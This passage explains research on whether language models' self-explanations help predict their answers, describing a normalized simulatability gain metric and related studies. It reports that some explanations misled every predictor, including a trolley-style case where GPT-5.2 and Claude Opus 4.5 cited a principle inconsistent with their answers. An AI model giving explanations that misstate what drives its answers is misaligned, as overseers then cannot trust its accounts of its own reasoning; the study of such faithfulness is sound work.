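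Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, such as patients, employees or moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two details. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case after seeing the answer to the first, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

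NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for *normalized simulatability gain*. If predictions were 70% accurate without explanations and 79% accurate with them, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, so every model's explanations improved predictions on average. A score of 100% wasn't possible because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues put the maximum for Qwen3-32B at 77.8%, and its explanations scored 35.6%.

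Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, so the researchers also replaced each model's explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, the scores were 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could supply. The small advantage of a model's own explanations is evidence that models have some information about how they answer, although for most of the families this advantage could come partly from access to their own reasoning traces.

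Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A preference for sparing the women fits both choices, while the stated principle fits only the first. However, the study recorded only one answer per question, so chance could explain an individual reversal.

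An explanation can predict a model's answers without having caused them. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and an explanation given afterward can describe the model's criteria accurately without having affected the answer. The test also doesn't measure whether a reason is true. If a model said that a normal resting heart trace rules out heart disease and followed that rule with every patient, its explanation would be false but would predict its answers very well.

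Two other studies support the general finding. Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), had both people and models make the predictions, using 50 questions with seven altered versions of each. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model explain its answer by editing the input in a way it expects to change the answer, then checks whether the answer changes. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Mayne and colleagues found no such clear trend among the leading commercial models, so the benefit of size may depend on the kind of explanation or level off.

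These tests suit reasons that state a general criterion, such as a patient's age. A reason that cites one invented fact is little help in predicting other cases, since nobody can infer from clause 14 of one lease how the model would read another. The altered question would have to concern the same lease and a different issue that the clause would settle. For example, if the model had written that clause 14 permits subletting with the landlord's written consent, someone who had read that explanation should be better at predicting what the model would tell a tenant who had only spoken to the landlord.
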